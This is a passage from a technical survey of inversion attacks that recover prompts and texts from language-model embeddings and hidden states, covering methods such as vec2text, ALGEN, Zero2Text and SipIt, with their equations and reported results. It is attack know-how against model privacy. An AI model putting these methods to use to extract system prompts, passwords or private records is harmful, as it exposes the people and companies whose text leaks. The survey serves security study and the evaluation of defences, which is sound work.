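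Ordinary instructions in a system prompt may therefore be easier to recover than the secrets they contain. Sentences about refunds use words that often occur together. A password made of unrelated words is more like Khodak's random collections, for which learned vectors were worse than random ones. None of these studies tested a text that mixes ordinary sentences with unrelated words.

It's also unclear how far these results carry over to the input embeddings of a language model. The vectors in these experiments came from methods that train directly on which words occur near each other, and Khodak's explanation depends on this. A language model learns its input embeddings as part of a large network that predicts the next token, so tokens from the same prompt may not end up as close together. The model's embedding table also contains near-duplicates such as "run" and "Run", which are easy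 to confuse. But an attacker gets far more equations from 4,096 dimensions than from the 300 in most of these tests. The closest test on a language model's own table is Song and Raghunathan's layer-0 experiment on BERT and ALBERT, but they reported the results only as a plot.

### Putting the tokens in order

Once the attacker has the bag, a language model can suggest an order. It assigns each ordering a probability,

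P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

and the attacker looks for the most probable ordering that uses each token exactly as often as the bag does. Trying every ordering is impossible for all but the shortest prompts. A beam search builds the text from left to right instead. At each step it extends a limited number of partial texts with tokens still left in the bag, and keeps the most probable results.

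The attacker can't use the average to confirm the result, and the language model tends to favour the usual version of an instruction. Mistakes are therefore most likely where a prompt differs from what other companies write, and those differences may be what the attacker wants to know. For a long prompt, the model may write fluent sentences but attach an exception to the wrong rule.

Lee and colleagues cite two earlier tests of how well word order can be inferred from a plain average. In one, a classifier given the average could tell which of two words came first in 70% of cases, because some words tend to come early in a sentence. In the other, a classifier had to detect whether neighbouring words had been swapped, and its accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing. These classifiers were far simpler than a modern language model, so an attacker using one of those models might do better.

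BERT's input layer adds a position vector to each input embedding. Averaging the results would not preserve the token order either, because the position vectors add up to the same total however the tokens are arranged. That total depends on the number of tokens, so it could help an attacker work out the prompt's length.

Averages can preserve order if they include vectors for pairs of neighbouring words, called bigrams. "Reveal the code, never the key" and "Reveal the key, never the code" have the same words but different bigrams, since only the first contains "code ," and only the second contains "key ,". Lee and colleagues proved that bigrams determine a sentence if at most one word repeats and that word occurs only twice. The first instruction meets this condition because "the" occurs twice and every other word occurs once.

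The vector for each pair needs some care. If it is simply the second word's vector minus the first's, nearly everything cancels in the sum:

(e₂ − e₁) + (e₃ − e₂) + … + (eₙ − eₙ₋₁) = eₙ − e₁

Lee and colleagues avoided this by passing the difference through a learned linear map and then the tanh function, which squeezes each coordinate between −1 and 1. Because tanh is not linear, the intermediate words no longer cancel out.

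They stored three summed vectors for each sentence, one for single words, one for pairs and one for triples. They recovered the words first, using basis pursuit. Knowing the words of a 25-word sentence left at most 625 possible pairs, compared with 4 trillion for the whole vocabulary. They then used orthogonal matching pursuit to find which pairs occurred. The pairs in turn limited the possible triples, which resolved most remaining ambiguities.

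This reconstructed 97.9% of the test sentences perfectly, including word order. For comparison, Lee and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, to compress sentences into a vector and reproduce them. It reproduced none of the test sentences perfectly, even though they proved that an LSTM could in principle compute all three of their sums. So even if a network is able to store word order, training may not teach it to do so in a form its decoder can use.

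### When the attacker lacks the embedding matrix

All of these methods need E or some other link between vectors and text. Without one, the same average would decode to a different prompt if the columns of the matrix were relabelled, and the attacker would have no reason to prefer one labelling over another.

An attacker who can submit texts and receive their averages can rebuild the matrix. A one-token text returns that token's vector, so 128,000 queries reveal the whole matrix. In general, no other choice of texts would reduce this number, because each answer contains d numbers and the matrix contains V × d. But the attacker may need only the vectors of the few thousand tokens likely to appear in the prompt.

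An attacker can also recover E from leaked pairs of texts and their averages. Each pair gives d linear equations for the entries of E, so the attacker needs at least as many pairs as there are distinct tokens in the leaked texts. The embeddings of tokens that never appear in those texts remain unknown.

The attacker may also have a table that is nearly right. For example, a company might fine-tune a public model and keep the new weights private, while the original table remains available. Mousavi and colleagues describe a version of sparse recovery for this situation, which estimates the error in the table, F, together with the weights:

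minimize ‖(E + F)w − y‖² + λ₁‖F‖² + λ₂ × (number of non-zero weights)

The second term keeps the assumed changes to the table small. Without that term, the attacker could make almost any bag fit the average by choosing a suitable F.

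## How is text recovered from a text-embedding vector?

A text-embedding model passes tokens through many layers to produce a vector, so an attacker can't write down a system of equations like the one for averages. In most attacks, the attacker instead trains a decoder on pairs of texts and vectors. In the most accurate attacks, the attacker also embeds each guess and compares the result with the stolen vector. These attacks can recover whole sentences because the vector depends on word order.

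### Recovering sets of words

The early attacks did not try to recover word order. In addition to the white-box attacks on BERT and ALBERT described earlier, Song and Raghunathan tried attacks with black-box access. They attacked four encoders in all, using 100,000 sentences.

The first of their two white-box attacks, the direct search, improves a guess in many small steps, which is impossible if each position must hold exactly one word. They therefore replaced the word at position i with a weighted mix of all the word vectors:

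v̂ᵢ = Vᵀ softmax(zᵢ / T)

Here V is the table of word vectors, zᵢ holds one adjustable score per word in the vocabulary, and T is a small number that pushes the mix towards a single word. The attacker adjusts the scores until the vector of the mixed text is close to the target, then takes the highest-scoring word at each position. On an LSTM encoder, this reached 56.9% precision and 56.5% recall. On BERT, where the direct search almost completely failed, the second attack, which uses a map to the average of word vectors, reached 50.3% precision and 49.2% recall.

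The black-box attacker instead trains a network on pairs of vectors and word sets. One version predicts separately whether each word in the vocabulary appears in the text. On BERT, most of the words it predicted were correct (89.7% precision), but it missed most of the words in the text (36.8% recall). Another version predicts one word at a time, taking into account the words already predicted. It had 60.2% precision and 59.3% recall on BERT, and 76.8% precision and 72.1% recall on ALBERT.

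For three of the four encoders, this word-by-word attack had a higher F1 than either white-box method. Someone with the encoder's weights could also run this attack, so the result shows only that the white-box methods made poor use of the extra access. The attack still worked well when its training sentences came from Wikipedia instead of books. F1 fell from 59.8 to 55.3 on BERT and from 74.3 to 72.3 on ALBERT, though the Wikipedia set was four times as large.

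### Guess, embed, correct

Three years later, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered complete texts in the right order. Their attack, vec2text, looks for the text whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the stolen vector e, where φ is the encoder:

x̂ = argmaxₓ cos(φ(x), e)

It approaches this text in rounds:

1. A first decoder turns e into a rough guess, x.
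2. The attacker submits the guess to the encoder and gets back its vector, ê = φ(x).
3. A second network, the corrector, takes in e, ê, the difference e − ê and the tokens of the guess, and writes a revised text.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the vectors match or a set number of rounds is over.

Both networks start from T5-base, a public language model with roughly 220 million parameters. T5 takes a sequence of token vectors as input, so a small added network expands each of the three vectors in step 3 into 16 vectors of the right size. For a 32-token guess, the corrector's input is 3 × 16 + 32 = 80 vectors.

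Morris and colleagues ran the first decoder on a large set of known texts and trained the corrector to turn each rough guess into the true text in one step. During an attack, the corrector runs repeatedly on its own output. The difference e − ê indicates how the guess's vector has to move, and the corrector learns from the training examples which changes in wording go with such differences.

In one of their examples, the hidden text is a sentence about the painter Nabo Gass, born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess gives his birth as 11 August 1974 in Erlangen, and its vector has a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the target. The second guess has the right month and year but the wrong day and an invented town, "Egeland", yet its similarity is 0.99. The third differs from the original only by a missing comma, and the fourth is exact. A reconstruction can therefore contain the wrong date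 even when its vector is almost right, which matters if the secret is a number or a code.

The attacker can also pursue several guesses at once with a beam search of width b. In each round, the corrector writes b revisions of each of the b current guesses, and the attacker embeds them all and keeps the b whose embeddings are closest to the target. At a width of 8, the largest that Morris and colleagues tried, recovering a single text takes up to 64 queries per round, or 3,200 over 50 rounds.

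### What the 92% figure depends on

In an often-cited result, Vec2text exactly recovered 92% of Wikipedia passages that had been cut off at 32 tokens and embedded with GTR-base, an open model for text search. The attacker had trained Vec2text on five million passages from the same source and used 50 rounds of correction with beam search.

The first decoder alone recovered none of the passages exactly, although its token F1 was 67. Fifty rounds without beam search raised exact match to 40.6%, and adding beam search raised it to 92.0%. The full attack recovered 60.9% of web passages of the same length embedded with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002.

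*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis and Langerak, 2025) repeated the GTR-base test on 1,000 passages with the published attack model and got 94.0%. Without beam search, it got 59.1%, well above the original 40.6%, so the intermediate results are less stable than the headline figure.

The attack depends heavily on querying the encoder while it runs. In a separate test, Morris and colleagues compared the normal corrector with one that never saw the vector of its latest guess. After 50 rounds without beam search, the normal corrector had recovered 52.0% of the texts exactly, and the other had recovered 4.2%. The choice of first guess made little difference. After 20 rounds, the corrector had recovered 50.0% of the texts exactly when it started from random tokens and 51.6% when it started from the first decoder's guess.

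Collecting the training data is cheap when the encoder is a public service. At OpenAI's 2023 prices, embedding five million documents of 70 tokens each cost $35. The slowest attack model took about two days to train on four GPUs.

Exact match can understate what an attacker learns. Morris and colleagues also attacked 32-token extracts from hospital notes. The patients' names had been removed from these notes, and other researchers had inserted invented ones in their place. Vec2text reconstructed only 26.0% of the extracts exactly but recovered 89.2% of the full names. Its errors were more common in specialized medical terms.

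Passwords are harder to recover because they have little meaning for a language model to exploit. Seputis and Langerak took passwords from a 2015 leak, embedded each one on its own, and ran vec2text without retraining it. With text-embedding-ada-002, the attack recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. With GTR-base, it recovered none. The hard passwords averaged 11.2 tokens and the easy ones 3.5, so length may explain part of the difference. They did not test how well the attack recovers a password from the middle of a longer prompt.

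### Longer texts and unfamiliar subjects

Exact recovery falls steeply as texts get longer. Morris and colleagues trained two attack models on MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, one for texts of up to 32 tokens and another for texts of up to 128. Using embeddings from text-embedding-ada-002, they exactly recovered 60.9% of texts of about 32 tokens and 8.0% of texts averaging 81 tokens. Token F1 fell much less, from 96 to 84.

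Part of this drop is unavoidable, since a longer text has more chances for an error. If each token were independently correct with the same probability, 60.9% at 32 tokens would imply 98.5% accuracy per token, and about 28% of 81-token texts would be recovered perfectly. The measured 8.0% corresponds to about 96.9% per token. So the error rate per token also roughly doubled, as one would expect if a vector of the same size has to encode more text.

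Morris and colleagues also ran the attack on other collections without retraining it, and Seputis and Langerak repeated some of these tests:

| Collection | Mean tokens | BLEU, original | BLEU, repeat | Token F1, original | Token F1, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 15.7 | 95.5 | 95.1 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| Signal1M | 23.7 | 80.7 | 57.7 | 92.5 | 80.1 |
| MS MARCO | 72.1 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 86.1 | 84.9 |
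| Natural Questions | 94.7 | 32.7 | 14.7 | 72.7 | 53.0 |
| TREC-News | 128.0 | 14.5 | 7.9 | 51.5 | 36.4 |

The repeat's results matched the original's on the shortest texts and on the training collection, but were often much lower elsewhere. Seputis and Langerak suspect that the original tests used attack models with more training, and they found that some of those tests used as few as 90 texts. The attack's performance is therefore less certain on unfamiliar texts than on familiar ones.

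The subject of a text also affects how well it can be recovered. The climate-related texts in Climate-Fever average 73.4 tokens, almost the same as those in MS MARCO, but their original BLEU score was 44.9, compared with 59.6 for MS MARCO. Among the collections averaging about 128 tokens, original scores ranged from 14.5 for news to 25.8 for nutrition texts.

Seputis and Langerak also found that an attack can fail on shorter texts. They had only the 128-token attack model for text-embedding-ada-002, because Morris and colleagues hadn't released the 32-token one. It recovered 4.8% of MS MARCO passages exactly when they were cut to 32 tokens, compared with 8.1% at 81 tokens. They attribute the drop to a mismatch with the length of the training texts, but say they have no clear explanation for its size. Length alone can't explain the drop, since the same model did very well on Quora questions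 half as long. The cut passages may be harder because they stop mid-sentence, unlike the questions and probably most of the model's training texts.

Few researchers have tested texts much longer than 128 tokens. In *ctELM*, Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed clinical-trial summaries averaging 304 tokens. They trained a small adapter to convert a summary's vector into a form Llama-3.1-8B can take as part of its input, then fine-tuned the model to generate the summary. The reconstructions' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 to those of the originals, compared with 0.70 for the published version of vec2text and 0.77 for vec2text after further training on such summaries.

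They didn't count recovered words or exact matches for these reconstructions. In the Nabo Gass example, the reconstruction had a similarity of 0.85 but gave the wrong birthplace and a birth year off by two decades. The 0.85 and 0.87 figures come from different encoders, so they aren't directly comparable, but 0.87 is weak evidence that an attacker could recover the details of a 304-token text.

Vec2text did better, at 0.82, when given a separate vector for each section of a summary. So a database that stores a vector for each short passage may expose more of the wording than one that stores a single vector per document.

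### Commercial models and texts of similar length

Comparisons between collections usually mix the effects of subject and length. To reduce this problem, Elaasar and Lopes used only texts of 60 to 80 characters, with 800 texts in each of five categories. They trained vec2text separately for GTR-base and two commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. The attack ran for at most five rounds, without beam search. The table shows the percentage of exact matches:

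| Texts | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Short code snippets | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

The health-related texts are user requests that contain words such as "symptom" or "vaccine", not medical records. Many may follow stock patterns like "What are the symptoms of…", which would make them easier to reconstruct, but Elaasar and Lopes did not test this explanation. Code came last for all three models. This may be because one wrong character can break a program, or because T5 saw little code in training, but the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

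The paraphrase test comes closest to isolating the effect of wording. For each general instruction, a language model wrote a version with the same meaning but different words and word order, again between 60 and 80 characters long. The exact-match rate was lower for the paraphrases with every encoder. For OpenAI's model, it fell from 24.5% to 19.8%. An attack that recovered only the meaning and then chose the most usual way to express it would do worse on unusual wording, which could explain the drop. But the paraphrases may also differ in style or in how the tokenizer splits them. The drop is also modest, given that with 800 texts, sampling error alone is about three percentage points either way for a rate near 25%.

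Elaasar and Lopes also scored the reconstructions with BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context. Every category of ordinary prose scored above 87 out of 100. But a high score doesn't guarantee that the details are right. In one of their examples, a question about the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults was reconstructed as one about its symptoms and treatment.

These percentages depend as much on the attack as on the encoders. From GTR-base vectors, this attack recovered 9.0% of short Wikipedia passages, while Morris and colleagues' earlier attack recovered 92% of longer ones. The later attack used a tenth as many rounds, had no beam search, and was trained on web text instead of Wikipedia. A more thorough search would probably recover more from the same vectors, so even the 47.4% is not an upper limit.

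The ranking of the encoders is also uncertain, because each result comes from a single training run and another attack might produce a different ranking. OpenAI's vectors have 1,536 coordinates, twice as many as GTR-base's, but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute the ranking to vector size. Elaasar and Lopes also did not run the attack without the target vector, so they can't tell how many matches came from guessing.

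### Attacks that need less access

Vec2text needs millions of training pairs for each encoder and must query that encoder throughout the attack. Several newer attacks drop one of these requirements.

Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, use a small set of leaked pairs and no queries. Their attack has three steps:

1. The attacker chooses an encoder of their own and trains a decoder for its vectors on 150,000 public texts. This takes about three hours on one graphics processor.
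2. The attacker runs the leaked texts through this encoder, which gives two vectors for each text, one from the victim's encoder and one from their own. They then find the matrix W that best converts the first kind into the second.
3. The attacker multiplies each stolen vector by W and passes the result to the decoder.

Step 2 is an ordinary least-squares problem. If the rows of E_V are the victim's vectors for the leaked texts and the rows of E_A are the attacker's, the solution is

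W = E_V⁺ E_A

where E_V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of E_V, a generalized inverse that also exists when the pairs are too few to determine W. Raelijohn and colleagues list ALGEN as needing only leaked vectors, but without the matching texts the attacker couldn't compute E_A.

With 1,000 leaked pairs, the attack reached a Rouge-L score of 41 out of 100 on text-embedding-ada-002. Rouge-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. With the same number of pairs, Vec2text stayed below 20 on the encoders that Chen and colleagues tested. The decoder seems to limit the attack most, because it scored only 54 on vectors from the attacker's own encoder, which need no conversion.

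Chen and colleagues also claim partial success with a single leaked pair, on the basis of a Rouge-L score of about 10. Random vectors scored 7. The formula explains why one pair achieves so little. If the leaked text has vectors v and a in the two systems, then W converts any stolen vector s into

sW = (s · v / ‖v‖²) a

So every stolen vector becomes a multiple of *a*, whatever its text was about. Supporting a claim of real recovery requires more pairs. With 30 pairs, the score was above 20.

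Even with 1,000 pairs, ALGEN captured a text's general content better than its details. For OpenAI's vectors, the F1 score for names, dates, numbers and similar items was 22. ALGEN also did worse when the decoder's training texts came from a different source than the stolen ones. On a set of web passages, its Rouge-L score was then 19 instead of 24.

The surrogate-encoder method in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* also works without queries, but Chen and colleagues say it needs about 8,000 leaked pairs. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that needs the encoder only beforehand, to embed two million training texts. Its network has about 78 million trainable parameters and reached 81.3% accuracy on Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a recent open model. This figure is probably the share of tokens recovered correctly, in which case nearly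 one in five was wrong.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, make the opposite trade. Their attack needs no leaked pairs and no training beforehand, but it queries the victim's encoder while it runs. Promptfoo's *LLM Security Database*, a security company's catalogue of attacks, and Raelijohn and colleagues describe how it builds the text piece by piece:

1. A ready-made language model proposes continuations of the text so far.
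2. The attacker embeds these candidates with a local encoder and uses a matrix W to convert the results into estimates of the victim's vectors.
3. Each candidate gets a score that combines its probability under the language model with the cosine similarity between its estimated vector and the stolen one. The attacker keeps the best few.
4. The attacker sends some of the candidates to the victim's encoder and uses the true vectors to improve W.

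The update in step 4 is similar to ALGEN's least-squares problem, except that W now converts the attacker's vectors into the victim's:

W = (EᵀE + λI)⁻¹ EᵀẼ

Each row of E is the local vector of a submitted candidate, and the matching row of Ẽ is the vector that the victim's encoder returned for it. The term λI keeps the problem solvable while there are only a few candidates. The attacker thus creates the pairs that ALGEN has to obtain from a leak, using texts that resemble the target more and more closely.

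Kim and colleagues designed the attack for cases where the attacker has no texts on the victim's subject. Because it relies on a language model to propose text, it could do poorly on passwords or unusual wording. Step 3 can discard the right continuation if the language model assigns it a low probability and W is still inaccurate.

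## What do a language model's hidden states reveal about its prompt?

A language model's hidden states can reveal much of its prompt's wording, even though they only have to help predict the next token. A text-embedding model, by contrast, learns to summarize a text in one vector. An attacker who has the language model's weights and the hidden states at every position can often recover a short prompt completely. Attacks that use only the last token's state, a prompt-level representation, recover roughly half the tokens of a 16-token passage and a smaller share of longer ones.

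### Different prompts almost never share a final state

The theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues is about the last token's state alone. If r(s; θ) is that state for a prompt s in a model with parameters θ, then with probability 1

s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

Mathematicians call such a map injective. The theorem assumes the following:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.
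- Every operation in the network is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. The common activation function GELU qualifies, but ReLU doesn't because it has a kink at zero.
- The initial parameters are random draws from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. Mini-batches are allowed, but the theorem as stated doesn't mention Adam, which developers commonly use.

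The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their states as a function of the parameters:

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw has no chance of landing on it, like a curve on a sheet of paper. The proof therefore needs only one choice of parameters for which the two prompts' hidden states differ. If the prompts end in different tokens, parameters that pass the last token's embedding through unchanged give different states. If the prompts differ only earlier, the parameters can make the last position attend almost entirely to the first token that differs. Nikolaou and colleagues then show that a gradient step can change the distribution of parameters, but a draw from the new distribution still has no chance of landing on the thin set.

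Unlike the mean input embedding, the last-token state can distinguish prompts that contain the same tokens in a different order. "Reveal the code, never the key" and "Reveal the key, never the code" have the same mean input embedding in every model, but their last-token states almost surely differ.

The theorem sets no minimum distance between states, though, so two that differ only in the twentieth decimal place would satisfy it. It also assumes exact arithmetic. Like an average of the same size, a 4,096-dimensional state stored at 16 bits per coordinate can encode only about 3,860 tokens, so some longer prompts must share a stored state, although nearly all possible prompts of that length are gibberish.

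Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states that real models produced for 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no identical states. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest states, and again found no identical states. In Gemma 3 1B, this second test covered over 343 billion pairs.

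The second test compared prompts that differ only in their last token. Neither test focused on long prompts that differ in one early token, such as a digit near the start of a system prompt.

### Decoding text from one state

The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the prompt, so attacks on a single state train a decoder. Rep2Text, the method of Zhao and colleagues, combines a small trained network, called the adapter, with an ordinary language model that writes the text. The adapter turns the state h into k vectors, which the language model receives in place of token embeddings:

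xᵢ = LN(Wₛh + gᵢx̃ᵢ), for i = 1, …, k

Here Wₛh is the state converted to the right size, x̃ᵢ is the i-th piece of the output of a two-layer network, gᵢ is a learned weight, and LN rescales the result. Each of the k vectors contains the whole state plus its own adjustment. Zhao and colleagues trained the adapter on 640,000 Wikipedia passages and left the language model unchanged.

They trained a separate adapter for each passage length, using Llama-3.1-8B for the shorter passages and Llama-3.2-3B for the longest. ROUGE-1 in the table is an F-score over single words that ignores their order, much like token F1. ROUGE-2 is the same score for pairs of neighbouring words. Another language model rated how well the names and the topic were preserved. All scores run from 0 to 1.

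| Tokens | Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Names | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8B | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 8B | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 32 | 8B | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 8B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 3B | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 128 | 3B | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| 256 | 3B | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.68 |

ROUGE-1 is 0.30 at both 128 and 256 tokens, but some of that score probably comes from words like "the" and "of", which any two long English texts share. The equal scores therefore don't show that the attack recovered twice as many words from the longer text. ROUGE-2 counts matching word pairs, which are less likely to occur by chance, and it falls to 0.07.

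Recovered text also loses details well before it loses the topic. In one example, a passage beginning "Rob James may refer to" was recovered as one about "Mark Jones". An attacker would learn that the text was a Wikipedia page listing people who share a name, but not which name.

To check how much of this came from the language prior, Zhao and colleagues trained an adapter on states paired with unrelated passages. Token F1 was 0.09, compared with 0.48 for correct pairs, so the state supplied most of the recovered words. But k was set to the number of tokens in the passage, which gave the attack information about its length. Setting k to 32 for 16-token passages gave worse results.

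Zhao and colleagues also adapted vec2text to last-token states and found that 50 rounds of correction did not improve its first guess. On Mistral-7B's states for Wikipedia passages of up to 32 tokens, vec2text had a token F1 of 0.31 with or without correction, compared with 0.42 for Rep2Text. They suggest that these states give the corrector less useful feedback than text embeddings do.

In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) report much higher scores for a single hidden state. They ran about 2.55 million prompts through Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and trained a decoder to recover each prompt from one final hidden state. A small network expands the state's 2,048 coordinates into 48 vectors, which T5-base turns into text. Across 1,024 test prompts, the reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to the originals, and 88.7% contained the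 prompt's secret keyword.

But the test was much easier than recovering an ordinary prompt. Every example told the model to say "hello" followed by a keyword, and nothing else. The state came from the step just before the model wrote the keyword, so it had to encode the keyword as the likely next token even if it retained nothing else.

The decoder did not recover the exact wording in the published examples. It reconstructed a prompt that began "Say the words 'hello coping'" as "Write 'hello coping' once, with no extra words." When the keyword was "sadness", the reconstruction contained "sleep" instead. The test states were estimated from physical measurements, which may have lowered the scores, and Alhalawani and colleagues give no results for exact states.

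### How SipIt works when every state leaks

SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, needs no trained decoder, but it does need the hidden state at every position. Suppose the vocabulary is again "the", "never", "reveal", "code" and "key", and the hidden prompt is "never reveal". The attacker has the model and two leaked states, h₁ and h₂.

1. The attacker runs the model on "the" and compares the result with h₁. It doesn't match, so they try "never", which does. The first token is "never".
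2. The attacker then runs the model on "never the", "never never" and "never reveal", comparing the second state with h₂ each time. The third attempt matches, so the second token is "reveal".

In the worst case, this takes 5 + 5 = 10 attempts. An attacker who had only h₂ could not confirm the first token on its own and would have to test up to 5 × 5 = 25 complete prompts.

With a realistic vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 4 × 10³⁰ possible six-token prompts, but SipIt needs at most 768,000 attempts to recover the right one. The theorem guarantees that the last state alone identifies the prompt, but SipIt needs the intermediate states to find it.

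SipIt uses gradients, which indicate how changing the input would change the state, to try likely tokens first instead of going in random order. On GPT-2 Small, this reduced the average time to recover a 20-token prompt from 3,890 seconds to 28. SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts exactly. About a tenth of them were random token sequences, so the attack doesn't depend on a prompt being predictable, whereas trained decoders partly do.

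SipIt could also recover a system prompt even if the user's message is unknown. The system prompt comes first, so its hidden states are the same whatever the user writes.

### Rounding and noise

A leaked state may differ from the attacker's calculation because of rounding or noise added by the system. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that SipIt still finds the right token if this error is smaller than Δ/2, where Δ is the smallest distance between the states that any two candidate tokens would produce after the correct earlier tokens. Within that limit, the leaked state is closer to the right candidate's state than to any other.

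In tests on versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B that store each weight in 4 bits, the SipIt attack recovered all 50 test prompts, each 10 tokens long. It tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token on average and took about two minutes per prompt on Mistral and nine on Llama, whose vocabulary is four times as large.

They also say that storing weights in 4 or 8 bits more than doubled the smallest distance between last-token states. They tested 4-bit and 8-bit versions of three models, and the distance was more than double that of the full-precision original in only four of the six cases. It was 1.8 times as large for 4-bit Llama and 1.5 times as large for 4-bit Mistral. These are raw distances, so part of the increase may reflect larger states.

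Rounding a model's weights produces a slightly different model, and an attacker with the same rounded weights can reproduce that model's states. The 4-bit test, which rounded the weights, is therefore weak evidence about a system that rounds its states or adds noise to them before storing them. Such a defence depends on the error exceeding Δ/2, and Δ can vary with the prompt and the layer.

### Searching for an embedding instead of a token

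*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* describes a slower attack that also works from left to right. At each position, it starts with an arbitrary vector in place of the token's embedding and adjusts it in small steps until the model's output is close to the leaked state. It then runs the model on each of the C tokens whose embeddings are nearest to this vector until one reproduces the state. If none does, it picks the nearest token.

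The paper tested this on the last layer of GPT-2 Small, using 10-token extracts from web pages. The attack recovered 66.9% of the prompts exactly with 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5% with 10,000.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* attributes this gain to the wider choice of candidates. But the second run also used up to 2,000 adjustment steps per token instead of 1,000, and covered 200 prompts instead of 450. In a separate test with 2,000 steps and still only 2,000 candidates, the attack recovered about 84%. So the extra steps probably explain around half of the gain.

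The same paper compared the two settings with SipIt on 100 prompts. The two settings recovered 73% and 96% of the prompts, taking 17.8 and 30.6 seconds per token respectively. SipIt recovered all 100, taking 0.65 seconds per token.

Most of the errors were in common words. In the run with 2,000 candidates, GPT-2's tokenizer marks 417 of the 542 wrong tokens as starting with a space, and the most frequent failures included "the", "and", "of" and the comma. According to the paper, this happens because the embeddings of such words lie close together, so a small error in the adjusted vector can lead to the wrong word.

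These are error counts rather than error rates, so common words would be near the top of the list even if every token were equally likely to fail, and the tokens for most English words start with a space. Still, the explanation would also account for why considering more candidates helps, since the right token is usually ranked near the top.

The paper also suggests, without testing it, that random passwords may be easier to recover than ordinary language. SipIt's success on random token sequences is consistent with this. In attacks on text-embedding vectors, by contrast, hard passwords were much harder to recover than easy ones.

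An attacker can also tell whether the recovery has worked without knowing the prompt. After choosing each token, they run the model on it and measure the distance between the resulting hidden state and the leaked one. This distance stays close to zero while the reconstruction is correct and jumps at the first wrong token. By the end of a prompt, the summed distances for correct and incorrect reconstructions differ by about ten orders of magnitude.

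### Distributed inference

In some systems, the user's device runs the first few layers of a model and sends the resulting hidden states to a server, which runs the remaining layers. This appears to protect the prompt because its text never leaves the device.

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng et al., 2025) tests what such a server could recover. Its attacks on models with known weights search for the input embeddings of all positions at once, then replace each with the nearest token. The first method, embedding recovery, adjusts every coordinate freely. The second, token basis selection, builds each embedding from a fixed set of directions and limits how much of each it can use, which keeps the search more stable in deep networks.

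They compared the methods on 479 instructions of up to 63 tokens, using the 32-layer version of Llama-2:

| Layer | Method | Exact match (%) | Token F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Embedding recovery | 52.6 | 88.2 |
| 8 | Embedding recovery | 6.1 | 87.9 |
| 8 | Token basis selection | 48.2 | 82.6 |
| 16 | Token basis selection | 31.7 | 69.1 |
| 24 | Token basis selection | 27.4 | 75.3 |
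| 32 | Token basis selection | 4.0 | 56.0 |

Token basis selection also recovered a long medical prompt (4,112 tokens) from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, with a token F1 of 86.9. If the hidden states at all positions leak, the attacker gets one vector per token, so the evidence grows with the prompt, whereas a single final state is the same size for any prompt length.

None of the long reconstructions from Llama-3-8B was exact, however. In one, the attack returned "boyfriend" where the original had "friend", because the two words have similar embeddings. On Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model, the same method exactly recovered 64% of the long prompts in one coding collection and 50% in another.

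Dong and colleagues also considered attackers who don't have the weights. If the target is a modified version of a public model, the attacker can train a copy of the public model to imitate the target's states and then search as before. This worked poorly, with a token F1 of at most 43 in their tests.

A trained decoder did better, although it requires the attacker to obtain the target's states for their own texts. Using the middle layer of Llama-3.1, it exactly recovered 61.4% of instructions that averaged 26 tokens and resembled its training data. Exact recovery fell to 13.0% on a collection of prompts averaging 89 tokens and to zero on another averaging 177 tokens, though token F1 on the latter was still 73.

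They tested four defences, including rounding and added noise, and concluded that none could stop the attack on models with unknown weights without making those models much less useful.

### Deeper layers are not reliably safer

In the Llama-2 results, exact match falls from 52.6% at layer 2 to 4.0% at layer 32. Much of this fall reflects the difficulty of the search rather than a loss of information about the prompt. At layer 8, switching methods raised exact match from 6.1% to 48.2%, though both methods used the same hidden states. Dong and colleagues found that the gradients in embedding recovery became enormous at this layer, which made the search unstable.

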